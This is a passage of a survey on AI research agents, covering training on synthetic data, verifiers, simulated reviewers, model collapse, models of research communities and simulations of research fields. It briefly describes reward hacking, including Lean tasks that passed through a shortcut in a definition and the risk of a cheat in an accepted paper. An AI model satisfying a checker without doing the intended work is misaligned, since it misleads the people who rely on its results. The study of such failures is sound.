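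Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, since the synthetic tasks use MLGym's file format and its cycle of reasoning and commands. Cai and Behl concede that they can't separate the effect of this familiarity from that of better research skills, and they tested on no other benchmark. Every synthetic task also came with a scoring program, so the student models weren't trained to choose a question or decide what would count as an answer.

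### Imitation, verifiers and simulated reviews

Cai and Behl's student models learned by imitation, predicting what the teacher did next. This can teach a small model how to use tools, read error messages and organise long tasks. But the student also picks up the teacher's bad habits, sees no solutions to problems the teacher couldn't solve, and gets no reward for new ideas.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't need a teacher model. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A model can therefore learn solutions that no earlier model produced. Ding and colleagues regard theorem proving as the purest case, because a proof assistant can check every attempt. DeepSeek-Prover and similar systems train this way, and some newer ones also write their own conjectures and try to prove them.

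The main danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to satisfy the verifier without doing the intended work. The Lean tasks that passed because of a shortcut in a definition show how this can happen even with a strict checker. Cai and Behl postponed reinforcement learning because a single attempt can involve a long training job and scores from different tasks are hard to put on one scale. Laboratory science is harder still. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

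Where no verifier exists, developers can use a simulated reviewer's scores instead. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to grade them. They trained CycleReviewer on reviews of about 4,200 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. On other ICLR papers, its scores differed from the average of the human reviewers by 0.92 points on a ten-point scale, while a single human reviewer differed from the others by 1.16.

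The writing model received the reference lists of real papers and wrote three new papers for each list. CycleReviewer graded all three, and the best and worst formed a training pair. If y⁺ is the better paper and y⁻ the worse one, the main part of the training loss is

loss = −log σ(β[ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)] − γ)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a paper, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts, and γ sets how large it should be. Training lowers the loss by making the better paper more likely than the worse one. A second term rewards the model for giving the better paper a high probability, regardless of the worse paper's probability. Without that term, the papers became repetitive, and the share that CycleReviewer accepted fell from 35% to 12%. Weng and colleagues repeated the cycle with new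 papers from the updated model.

This loss does not depend on whether a paper is true. To save time, Weng and colleagues also had the model invent its experimental results during training, so training rewarded results that looked plausible. They labelled these results as fabricated and left real experiments to other systems.

The trained model's papers scored 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted conference papers. Reinforcement learning added only 0.24 points. Most of the model's ability came from the earlier stage, in which it learned to imitate about 12,700 published papers.

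CycleReviewer agreed well with people about human-written papers, but its scores became much less reliable when Weng and colleagues used them to pick the best of 100 generated papers. This selection raised the average simulated score to 7.02, about 1.3 points above the accepted human papers. Three human experts gave papers selected in the same way an average of 4.8, which is 1.6 points below the 6.4 that accepted ICLR papers had received from their own reviewers. The two comparisons use different sets of accepted papers, and only three experts took part. Still, the gap suggests that heavy selection finds papers that suit this particular reviewer, which makes its scores an unsafe target for optimisation.

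The experts preferred these papers to the first AI Scientist's papers, which averaged 3.6, so the method probably taught the model something about planning and presenting a study. A later system, DeepReview, tries to improve the reviewer by training it to retrieve evidence and structure its arguments. Better reviews would help, but a reviewer that only reads a paper can't tell whether the author ran the experiment.

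### The argument that models degrade on their own output

All three methods use model-generated material, and repeating them many times brings a further risk. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that when each model learns from the previous model's output, errors accumulate until the models no longer reflect the original data. They call this model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first, and the output later narrows to a few common ones.

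Sampling alone can cause this, even if each model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose one paper in 1,000 uses an unusual but useful method, and a model generates 1,000 papers for its successor. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those papers can't learn the method, and neither can any later model in the line. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that, when each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last, the spread of the curve shrinks to zero.

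The researchers tested this on language by training successive versions of a small model, OPT-125m, on text that the previous version had generated from Wikipedia articles. With no original text after the first generation, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, so the later models predicted real text less well. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

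### Keeping real data in the mix

Developers have no obvious reason to discard their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if each generation's synthetic data replaces the old data or is added to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and measured prediction error as a loss, where lower is better. One model's loss began at 1.82. It rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth when they replaced the data, but fell slightly, to 1.74, by the fourth generation when they accumulated it. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because a set of the same size without the original stories gave a loss of 2.18. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of discarding the original data, not of discarding human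 writing.

Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first model. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is nE. If the data accumulate, each new generation's noise gets a smaller share of the total, and the error is

E × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10E with replacement but only about 1.55E with accumulation.

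Accumulation worked better in some settings than in others. In a model that generates faces, errors still grew, though slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulation only delays the decline. The dispute is partly about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays within a limit, while others ask whether the synthetic data did any harm.

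Researchers agree more about the value of new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes work in which regularly adding real data prevented collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the proportion of real data has to stay high enough.

### Selecting output that passes a check

Another reply is to train only on output that a verifier accepts. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* by training models to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Their first model learned from 200,000 correct examples and got 20.2% of new problems right. A second model, trained on 10 million of the first model's unchecked answers, did worse. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

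The first model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first. At least one of its 50 most likely answers was right on 60.4% of problems, but its top-rated answer was right on only 19.2%. A stronger model doesn't necessarily choose better. When Feng and colleagues used Llama 3 to select news summaries written by the weaker Llama 2, the result was about as good as random selection.

They also derived how good a verifier has to be. Suppose a fraction p of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the right answers and ψ of the wrong ones. With two possible answers to each question and unlimited data, training succeeds if

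p < φ / (φ + ψ)

This is the condition for right answers to outnumber wrong ones after selection. With no verifier, φ and ψ are equal, and training fails once more than half the answers are wrong. With a perfect verifier, ψ is zero, and training can succeed on almost any dataset.

A verifier's systematic errors matter more over many rounds of training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a linear regression model can improve at first but eventually converges on the verifier's estimate of the parameters. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's parameters and that estimate is at most ρ^(2k) times its starting value, plus some sampling noise, where ρ is below 1. If the verifier's estimate is slightly wrong, the early gains level off or reverse.

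Their experiment with handwritten digits followed this pattern. The first image generator was trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the new images for further training. The generator reached an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality fell sharply, and with weak verifiers it levelled off early or declined. The strong verifier had itself been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly received information from them.

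### A community that trains on its own papers

An agent research community could combine these methods by training new agents on its own research record. Unverified papers are the hard case because neither reply to model collapse fully applies to them. The community could keep the human literature in its training data, but agents write much faster than people, so the human share would shrink. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each generation adds the same amount of data. They mention an earlier experiment in which accumulation seems to have failed when each generation added twice as much as all the data before it.

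Selection is difficult because no program can check most scientific conclusions. The usual substitute is another language model, such as The AI Scientist's lenient Automated Reviewer. If ICLR's decisions were always right, this reviewer would accept 83% of good papers (φ = 0.83) and 45% of bad ones (ψ = 0.45). Feng and colleagues' formula would then let training succeed with up to about 65% bad papers, compared with 50% without a reviewer. This is only a rough illustration, since papers are not yes-or-no answers. A reviewer that shared the research agents' mistakes would accept bad papers as readily as good ones, and the limit would drop back to 50%. By Yi and colleagues' argument, repeated training would then move the whole community towards the reviewer's opinions. A successful cheat in an accepted paper would also become an example for later agents to imitate.

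A simulated community's record need not be purely synthetic. When the agents in Research City train a model and measure its perplexity, the measurement is new information that no language model made up, but the agents choose the question and draw the conclusions. A training set built from code, raw results and failed runs would therefore be safer than one built from finished papers, provided that software, not the agents, recorded the results.

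Nobody appears to have tried the full proposal, in which a community does research, trains new agents on the record and has them continue the work, though companies may have done so without publishing it. Cai and Behl trained student models on transcripts of separate attempts at scored tasks, but did not use the students' work to train another generation. Weng and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing, review and training, but with one writing model and invented results. Theorem provers have trained repeatedly on their own verified work, but their field has an unusually good verifier. Communities such as Research City and the Station keep a shared record, but their agents read it rather than train on it.

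### New data from automated laboratories

Periodic Labs, co-founded by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, wants to produce new real data instead. It launched in 2025 with $300 million, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. It plans to have AI scientists run automated laboratories and learn from the results, starting with materials such as superconductors. In its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company promises gigabytes of data from each experiment, including negative results, which scientists seldom publish.

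The founders of Periodic Labs argue that leading models have already used up the text on the internet, which Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) puts at around 10 trillion tokens. That estimate is probably too low, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. The argument about data quality is stronger. In *investing in periodic labs*, the investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in the company, gives the example of formation enthalpy, the heat that a compound absorbs or releases as it forms from its elements. It says the published values are too noisy to train a good predictive model. Careful new measurements might fix this problem, but more text would not.

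A laboratory supplies both fresh data and a verifier, because an experiment shows whether a material conducts without resistance, whatever the model predicted. Such laboratories already exist on a smaller scale. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to the robot scientist Eve, which now proposes and interprets experiments on yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

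Software still has to turn the instrument readings into a result, and it can get this wrong. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. A model trained on such identifications would learn the laboratory's mistakes as facts. The machines also need people to keep them running, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests. Since an experiment costs far more than a page of generated text, a company that trained on both would have to limit the text so that measurements remained a meaningful share of the training data.

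## What mathematical models say about large research communities

Anyone who can run one research agent can run a thousand copies for about a thousand times the price. Philosophers and economists have long used mathematical models to study how large groups of researchers should divide their work and share results, usually with human scientists in mind. Each model relies on assumptions that may not hold for agents.

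### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Suppose two methods might solve a problem, and everyone agrees the first is more promising. If all the researchers choose it, the community fails whenever only the second would have worked. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) worked out how the community should divide itself between the two.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort. In one version of the model, n researchers using the first method succeed with probability p₁(1 − e^(−kn)), where k sets how quickly the method responds to extra people. The first few researchers therefore add the most. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both work. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the first method is

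n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For example, with 100 researchers, p₁ at 60%, p₂ at 30% and k at 0.1, the best split under the formula is about 53 people on the first method and 47 on the second, which gives an 89% chance of success. If everyone used the first method, the chance would be 60%. With 10,000 researchers, the best split is almost exactly even, but the chance of success rises only to 90%, the sum of p₁ and p₂. Beyond a certain size, extra researchers help only if they work on other methods.

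Kitcher found that self-interest can produce nearly the same division. If the person who solves the problem wins a prize, a crowded method gives each researcher a smaller chance of winning, so some switch to the other. In the example, about two thirds stay with the first method, and the community's chance of success is still about 89%. Self-interest can fail to divide a very large community this way if a method needs many people before it produces anything, because one person gains nothing by switching alone. Kitcher's remedy is to organize researchers into laboratories, whose directors can move a whole group at once. The lead agents in Research City could do this, since each directs about a hundred others.

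Copies of one language model are close to Kitcher's worst case, in which everyone weighs the evidence identically, but their operator can assign them to different methods. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who controls the whole scientific workforce and judges every theory's merits perfectly. An operator has that control but not perfect judgment. The formula also assumes that each extra researcher makes a fresh attempt. If a thousand agents all try the same thing, the extra agents add cost without improving the odds.

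### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who, unlike Kitcher's, don't know their options in advance and have to discover them. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents a possible approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. "Followers" move towards better squares that others have already visited, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited ones.

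Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that mavericks need more resources because they can't borrow their neighbours' techniques, and recommended combining many followers with a few mavericks.

Much of this contrast came from a programming error. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found that the code let followers move to visited squares of equal height, although the published rule required greater height. On the flat plain, a lone follower stepped back onto its own trail and then moved between the same two squares forever. In the corrected simulation, ten followers found both peaks in 79% of runs and ten mavericks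 in 75%. Groups of 100 mavericks still explored more of the hills (37%) than groups of 100 followers (23%). But adding 50 mavericks did not help the followers, who then explored 21% of the hills.

Alexander and colleagues also tested a population whose only rule was to steer away from nearby agents. A hundred of these agents typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 54 for mavericks. On this landscape, a designer could get good results by keeping identical agents apart, without giving them different personalities.

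The benefit of copying colleagues also depends on the shape of the landscape. On two smooth hills, good approaches lie next to each other, so a colleague's success is a useful clue. Alexander and colleagues also built rugged landscapes, where the value of one belief depends on many others, and found that copying colleagues' improvements made no real difference. When they made the landscape more regular, copying cut the number of steps needed by half to four fifths. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a research topic has.

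Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, built another landscape model in which dividing the work does help, provided the scientists are flexible enough to change topics and know something about work unlike their own. AI agents may meet both conditions better than people do, because they read widely and have no careers to protect.

Weisberg and Muldoon's model also assumes, less plausibly, that every visit reveals an approach's true value without using any resources. Alexander and colleagues point out that if one scientist misjudges a peak and publishes the mistake, mavericks may avoid that peak for a very long time. A community of agents could likewise abandon a good idea after one badly run experiment, unless some of them have the job of repeating earlier work.

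### Sharing every result at once

Mistakes can also spread because researchers pay attention to one another. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both trials slightly favor the old one.

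If all four researchers see both results and update their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, even the most optimistic estimate falls to 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so the community never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

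Zollman simulated small communities with different patterns of communication. Communities in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results took longer to reach agreement than those in which everyone saw all the results, but they reached the truth more often. Results that were misleading by chance reached only a few researchers at first, so others had time to collect better evidence.

Later work showed that this effect occurs only under quite special conditions. Zollman had set the success rates of the two options at 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that, for ten researchers, the advantage of limited sharing fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success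 rates, limited sharing led to the truth in 100% of runs and full sharing in 99.12%, but limited sharing took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for full sharing. Zollman (2025) now concludes that there is no single answer to whether more connections help.

Larger groups do better in the model because each researcher collects independent data. The results therefore seem to favour full sharing among thousands of agents only when those agents also collect independent data. If a thousand agents use the same faulty dataset, the size of the group offers little protection against its errors.

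The model also assumes that researchers always pursue the option they currently think best. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model in which researchers sometimes try the other option, and full sharing can then work better than limited sharing. An operator could copy this by reserving part of the computing budget for unpopular ideas, which would probably have a smaller downside than slowing all communication. Research City's agents share results at periodic conferences, and Asaria and colleagues regard how often to hold them as an open question.

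### Judges that share errors

Communities of agents often use other agents to review papers or proposals, and averaging more reviews should make the verdict more accurate. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance v, a measure of its typical size, the average of n independent judges has an error variance of v/n. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is therefore worth only this many independent judges:

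n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.1, 1,000 judges are worth about 10.

| Judges on the panel | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is at most as good as 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation between the panel's judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.01 are nearly as good as a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, so money is usually better spent on finding less correlated judges than on adding copies.

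The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, which is a reasonable approximation for copies of one model, though r could well be higher than 0.1. Judges built on different models should have a lower correlation, but probably not zero. The formula also leaves out any bias that applies to every paper. If all the judges are as lenient as The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, their average score will be precise but still lenient.

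### Testing hypotheses in bulk

Agents that test many hypotheses can also produce many false positives. Suppose they test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (80% power), they find about 8 of the 10. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also get about 50 positive results from the 990 false hypotheses, so only about 14% of the positive results are true. Testing a million hypotheses with the same proportion true would leave that percentage unchanged but produce about 57,500 positive results to check.

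Independently replicating each positive result once removes most of the false ones. With the same power and error rate, about 6 of the 8 true findings pass again, along with 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones. About 72% of the surviving results are then true, but one or two real discoveries are lost.

The improvement is much smaller if the replication repeats the first test's errors. Suppose half of the false positives came from a flaw in a dataset, and the second team uses the same data. Those 25 results pass again, along with about one of the other false positives. That leaves 6 true results and 26 false ones, so only about 20% of the results that passed both tests are true.

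The Research City group that retested model growth avoided some of this danger by rebuilding its training data. The model it trained from scratch performed quite differently from the one in the earlier paper, so the group compared its results only with its own baseline. But because both groups use similar models, they can share errors of interpretation, which rebuilding the data can't remove.

The result in this example depends most on how many of the hypotheses are true. If agents chose better hypotheses, so that 100 of the 1,000 were true, about 64% of the positive results would be correct before any replication. The 5% error rate may also be too low, because an agent can easily analyse the same data in many ways and report only an analysis that gave a positive result. Ten independent attempts at a false hypothesis have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

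Cheap experiments also allow a stricter standard. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would leave about 1 false result instead of 50. In a standard comparison of two averages, keeping the same statistical power would take a little over twice as much data. An agent working entirely on a computer can often collect the extra data, but a biology laboratory may not be able to.

### Bottlenecks

Even a community that made no mistakes would have to wait for its experiments. If a fraction b of a project can't go any faster, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

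1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If experiments take 30% of a project's time and agents do the rest 100 times faster, the project takes 30.7% of its original time, so it is about 3.3 times faster. Making the agents even faster would hardly help, because the experiments alone take 30% of the original time.

This calculation assumes that the agents need as many experiments as before and run them just as slowly. If they chose their experiments well enough to need only half as many, the speed-up would be about 6.4. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that whether they can do this depends on how good ideas are distributed. If good ideas are scattered at random, only testing can find them, and AI doesn't help. If they follow a pattern, AI could use it to predict which ideas are worth testing.

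*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) gives a more general model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same agents could therefore speed up software research a great deal and drug trials very little.

Adding agents also can't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual economic models for assuming that enough researchers working at once could produce progress at any speed, even if each extra researcher is less useful. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to explosive technological growth, but thinks limits on parallel work could delay it. Agents can run many separate projects at once, so a large community may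 produce far more results per year without finishing any single project much sooner.

### Easy and hard improvements

The models described so far assume that agents can do the same work as people, given enough time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption. It treats AI R&D, the work of developing better AI systems, as picking apples from a tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, and an agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top. The low apples are the improvements an agent can make, whether or not people find them easy.

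Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, the share still on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first part is the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can reach. If λ is 0.4, agents working alone will always leave at least 60% of the apples, however many copies run. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, agents can reduce the remainder from 50% to 30%. Agents pick fewer apples in this case, but fewer are left at the end because people have already picked some of the high ones.

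The cheapest strategy is to use agents first and switch to people once both give the same return on the next dollar. If λ is 0.4 and agents find low apples ten times faster per dollar than people do, the switch should come when five sixths of the low apples are gone. After that, people remove the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the agents arrived. Each new generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress, followed by a return to the old rate. Other models of automated research usually predict a lasting acceleration, because they assume that AI either makes every researcher more productive or can fully substitute for a researcher.

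Cunningham and Shetty support their model with evidence from early 2026. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, a human-designed training method called Muon cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon came early in the contest, when there was more time to save, so the comparison favours the human work.

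The size of the jump is uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to an already optimised program, and in another that they could add about a month's worth. They stress that running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. Their estimates apply to the agents of March 2026. Agents have since proved research-level theorems, so they can clearly do more now, at least in mathematics.

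Agents that improve AI systems could also extend their own reach. In a second version of the model, the next generation's reach grows by β for each unit of apples picked. Progress then continues without human help if β × f(λ) is greater than 1, where f(λ) is the density of apples at the top of the agents' current reach. If apples are too sparse there, progress stalls until people find more improvements. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't estimate β or f(λ).

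In practice, the jumps may blur into a smoother curve, because companies release new models often and each human discovery can make easier improvements available to agents. The basic model leaves out these new improvements. It also assumes that λ depends only on the agent, so a thousand copies can reach no higher than a single copy can. This is plausible for copies that repeat the same search separately, but less so for a community whose members build on one another's results. If agents can combine several small findings into one that no single agent would have made, λ would rise with the community's size and organisation.

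## Simulated human research fields compared with the real record

The simulated researchers in mathematical models of science follow a few simple rules. A language model can imitate a scientist in more detail by reading that person's publications and writing what they might publish next, which can then be compared with what they did publish. SUTO, the simulation of more than 40,000 researchers, doesn't allow this comparison because its agents submit existing papers instead of writing their own.

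### ResearchTown: reconstructing a hidden paper

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ResearchTown*, represent a research community as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. Each node is a researcher or a paper. The links record who wrote a paper, who could review it and which papers it cites. In an ordinary graph neural network, each node combines numerical messages from its neighbours. In ResearchTown, the messages are text and a language model combines them, in three stages:

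1. **Reading.** The model reads the abstracts of a researcher's earlier papers and writes a profile of that person's expertise.
2. **Writing.** An agent for each author combines the profile with the abstracts of the cited papers and proposes a new paper. Another call to the model merges the proposals.
3. **Reviewing.** Agents with reviewers' profiles read a full paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, and score it.

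To test the writing stage, Yu and colleagues hide a real paper but keep its authors and reference list. The agents then answer five questions about the missing paper: what the problem is, why it matters, why it is hard, why nobody has solved it, and what the approach and results are. A language model summarises the real paper in the same form. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If aᵢ is the vector for a generated answer and bᵢ the one for the real answer, the score is

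(cos(a₁, b₁) + … + cos(a₅, b₅)) / 5

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Yu and colleagues multiply the score by 100. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences held in 2024:

| What the agents receive | All papers | Easiest third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.1 | 46.4 | 45.9 |
| The authors' profiles | 55.2 | 56.9 | 53.3 |
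| The cited papers | 65.3 | 74.4 | 56.0 |
| Both | 67.5 | 73.8 | 60.9 |

A model given no information about the paper already scores 46, so a score of 67.5 doesn't mean that the agents got two thirds of the paper right. Most of the improvement comes from the reference list. The simulated authors add only 2.2 points beyond that, and about 0.3 with two other language models.

Yu and colleagues emphasise the hardest third of papers, where including the papers' authors as well as the cited papers raises the score by almost five points. But they defined the hardest papers as those on which the model did worst with only the cited papers. Almost any other method would look better on papers chosen that way, so the gain is probably exaggerated.

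The simulated reviews matched real ones less closely, scoring about 51 for strengths and 47 for weaknesses. These scores barely changed when the model read the paper alone, without simulated reviewers or cited papers.

### Academic Simulacra: forecasting from past work

ResearchTown's agents see the hidden paper's references, which nobody has until the research is under way. *Academic Simulacra* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents less help. It simulated 2,686 scholars to forecast the ideas in 1,400 papers from seven computer science conferences in 2024. For most papers, one agent played the first author and another the last author, and each read the titles and abstracts of up to ten of that author's recent papers. The first-author agent suggested research directions, and the last-author agent criticised and selected them. A third agent then extracted about seven ideas from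 each discussion.

Choi and colleagues compared each idea with a short summary of the real paper's main idea and kept the best match. The average similarity was about 0.38 on a scale where 1 means identical. Random earlier papers from the same conference scored about 0.22, as did pairs of different papers from the same year.

This comparison favours the agents, because their score is the best of about seven attempts and the random score is an average. For a single random paper, Choi and colleagues report a mean of 0.198 and a standard deviation of 0.102. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of seven random papers would average about 0.198 + 1.35 × 0.102, or 0.34. By this rough estimate, more than half of the agents' advantage could come from having several attempts.

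The random papers are also by other authors. Scientists often continue their earlier work, so an author's own previous paper might match the new one as well as the agents' ideas do. Choi and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so their results can't support their suggestion that the agents do more than repeat past work.

### What similar text can show

High similarity usually means that two texts share a topic, but their ideas may still differ. In one of Choi and colleagues' ten best matches, the agents' proposal and the real paper both addressed implicit discourse relations, the unstated links between sentences. The agents proposed contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples, while the real paper let each pair of sentences have more than one label. The similarity was still 0.78. In a more impressive match, the agents proposed using event cameras, which record changes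 in brightness, to work out the shape of objects under changing light, and the real paper also used an event camera to reconstruct scenes.

Similarity is also weak evidence that a result is true. Two abstracts that report opposite results from the same experiment could score almost as high as two that agree. Neither group's agents ran experiments, so anything they wrote about results was a guess.

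Vague ideas have an advantage in tests that compare models' ideas with later papers, because more papers can match them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for five ideas on each of 52 machine-learning topics, at 12 monthly cut-off dates. A language model then looked for matches among papers from roughly the next four months. With the most successful prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-14B had at least one match in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1. But a judge that hadn't seen the later papers rated Qwen's ideas much broader, at 6.5 on a 12-point scale against 3.6. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen's lead came from this breadth. Human judges may not be able to settle the question either, since those in an earlier version of the experiment agreed only slightly more often than they would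 have by chance.

### PreScience: seven predictions about AI research

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its collaborators, divides the problem into parts to see where prediction fails. The dataset covers 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, plus their main references and their authors' earlier work, for a total of 502,000 papers. Systems must predict the second year of papers and can use the first year to learn.

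| Task | What the system predicts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | The other authors, given the first author | 0.49 |
| Prior work | The most influential references, given the authors | 0.15 |
| Contribution | The title and abstract, given those references | 5.86 out of 10 |
| Citations | The number of citations in the first year | Rank correlation of 0.53 |
| Future combinations | Earlier papers that later work will cite alongside this one | 0.38 |
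| Topic trends | The change in each topic's share of papers | 17% of variation explained |
| Topic-pair trends | The same for pairs of topics | 19% of variation explained |

The collaborator, prior-work and combination scores measure how close the right answers are to the top of a ranked list, with 1 as a perfect score. Counting past joint papers gives 0.40 for collaborators, but the standard methods almost never predicted a first collaboration between two people.

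For the contribution task, a language model rates how closely a generated abstract matches the real one on a scale from 1 to 10, a measure Ajith and colleagues call LACER. The model is given five sets of examples, each ranging from a related earlier paper (scored 1) to a paraphrase of the real abstract (scored 10). Its rankings agreed with experts' rankings about as well as the experts agreed with one another, although the experts were members of the PreScience team.

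GPT-5 scored 5.64, and a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature scored 5.86. A randomly chosen reference from the real paper, submitted as the prediction, scored 4.31. The agent's score was therefore only about a quarter of the way from the score for copying a reference to the score for paraphrasing the answer. The scale is also uneven, since the examples place a typical reference at 1 rather than near 4.31.

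GPT-5 was also the judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged a sample of 1,000 papers instead, the models ranked in much the same order, but GPT-5's lead over the random reference shrank from about 1.4 points to 0.6.

### A simulated year of AI research

Ajith and colleagues then linked three of the tasks to simulate AI research from October 2024. On each simulated day, the program drew a realistic number of papers and picked a first author for each. It predicted the co-authors, selected references for the team and had GPT-5 write a title and abstract. The new papers joined the literature, so later papers could cite them. The researchers simulated the full year six times, with about 250 papers a day.

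To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 100 papers from each month and used LACER to compare each with its ten closest neighbours from the same month. The simulated papers resembled one another more than real papers did. Their novelty also fell over the year when measured against all earlier papers, including simulated ones. This decline largely disappeared when they were compared only with literature from before the simulation. GPT-5's new papers were therefore becoming more similar to its own recent papers, rather than to older human ones.

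The repetition came from GPT-5 reading and extending its own work. Nobody retrained it on its output, so this isn't model collapse in the usual sense. Agent research communities with a shared archive also read and extend their own work, but they can run experiments, and unexpected results might push them in new directions.

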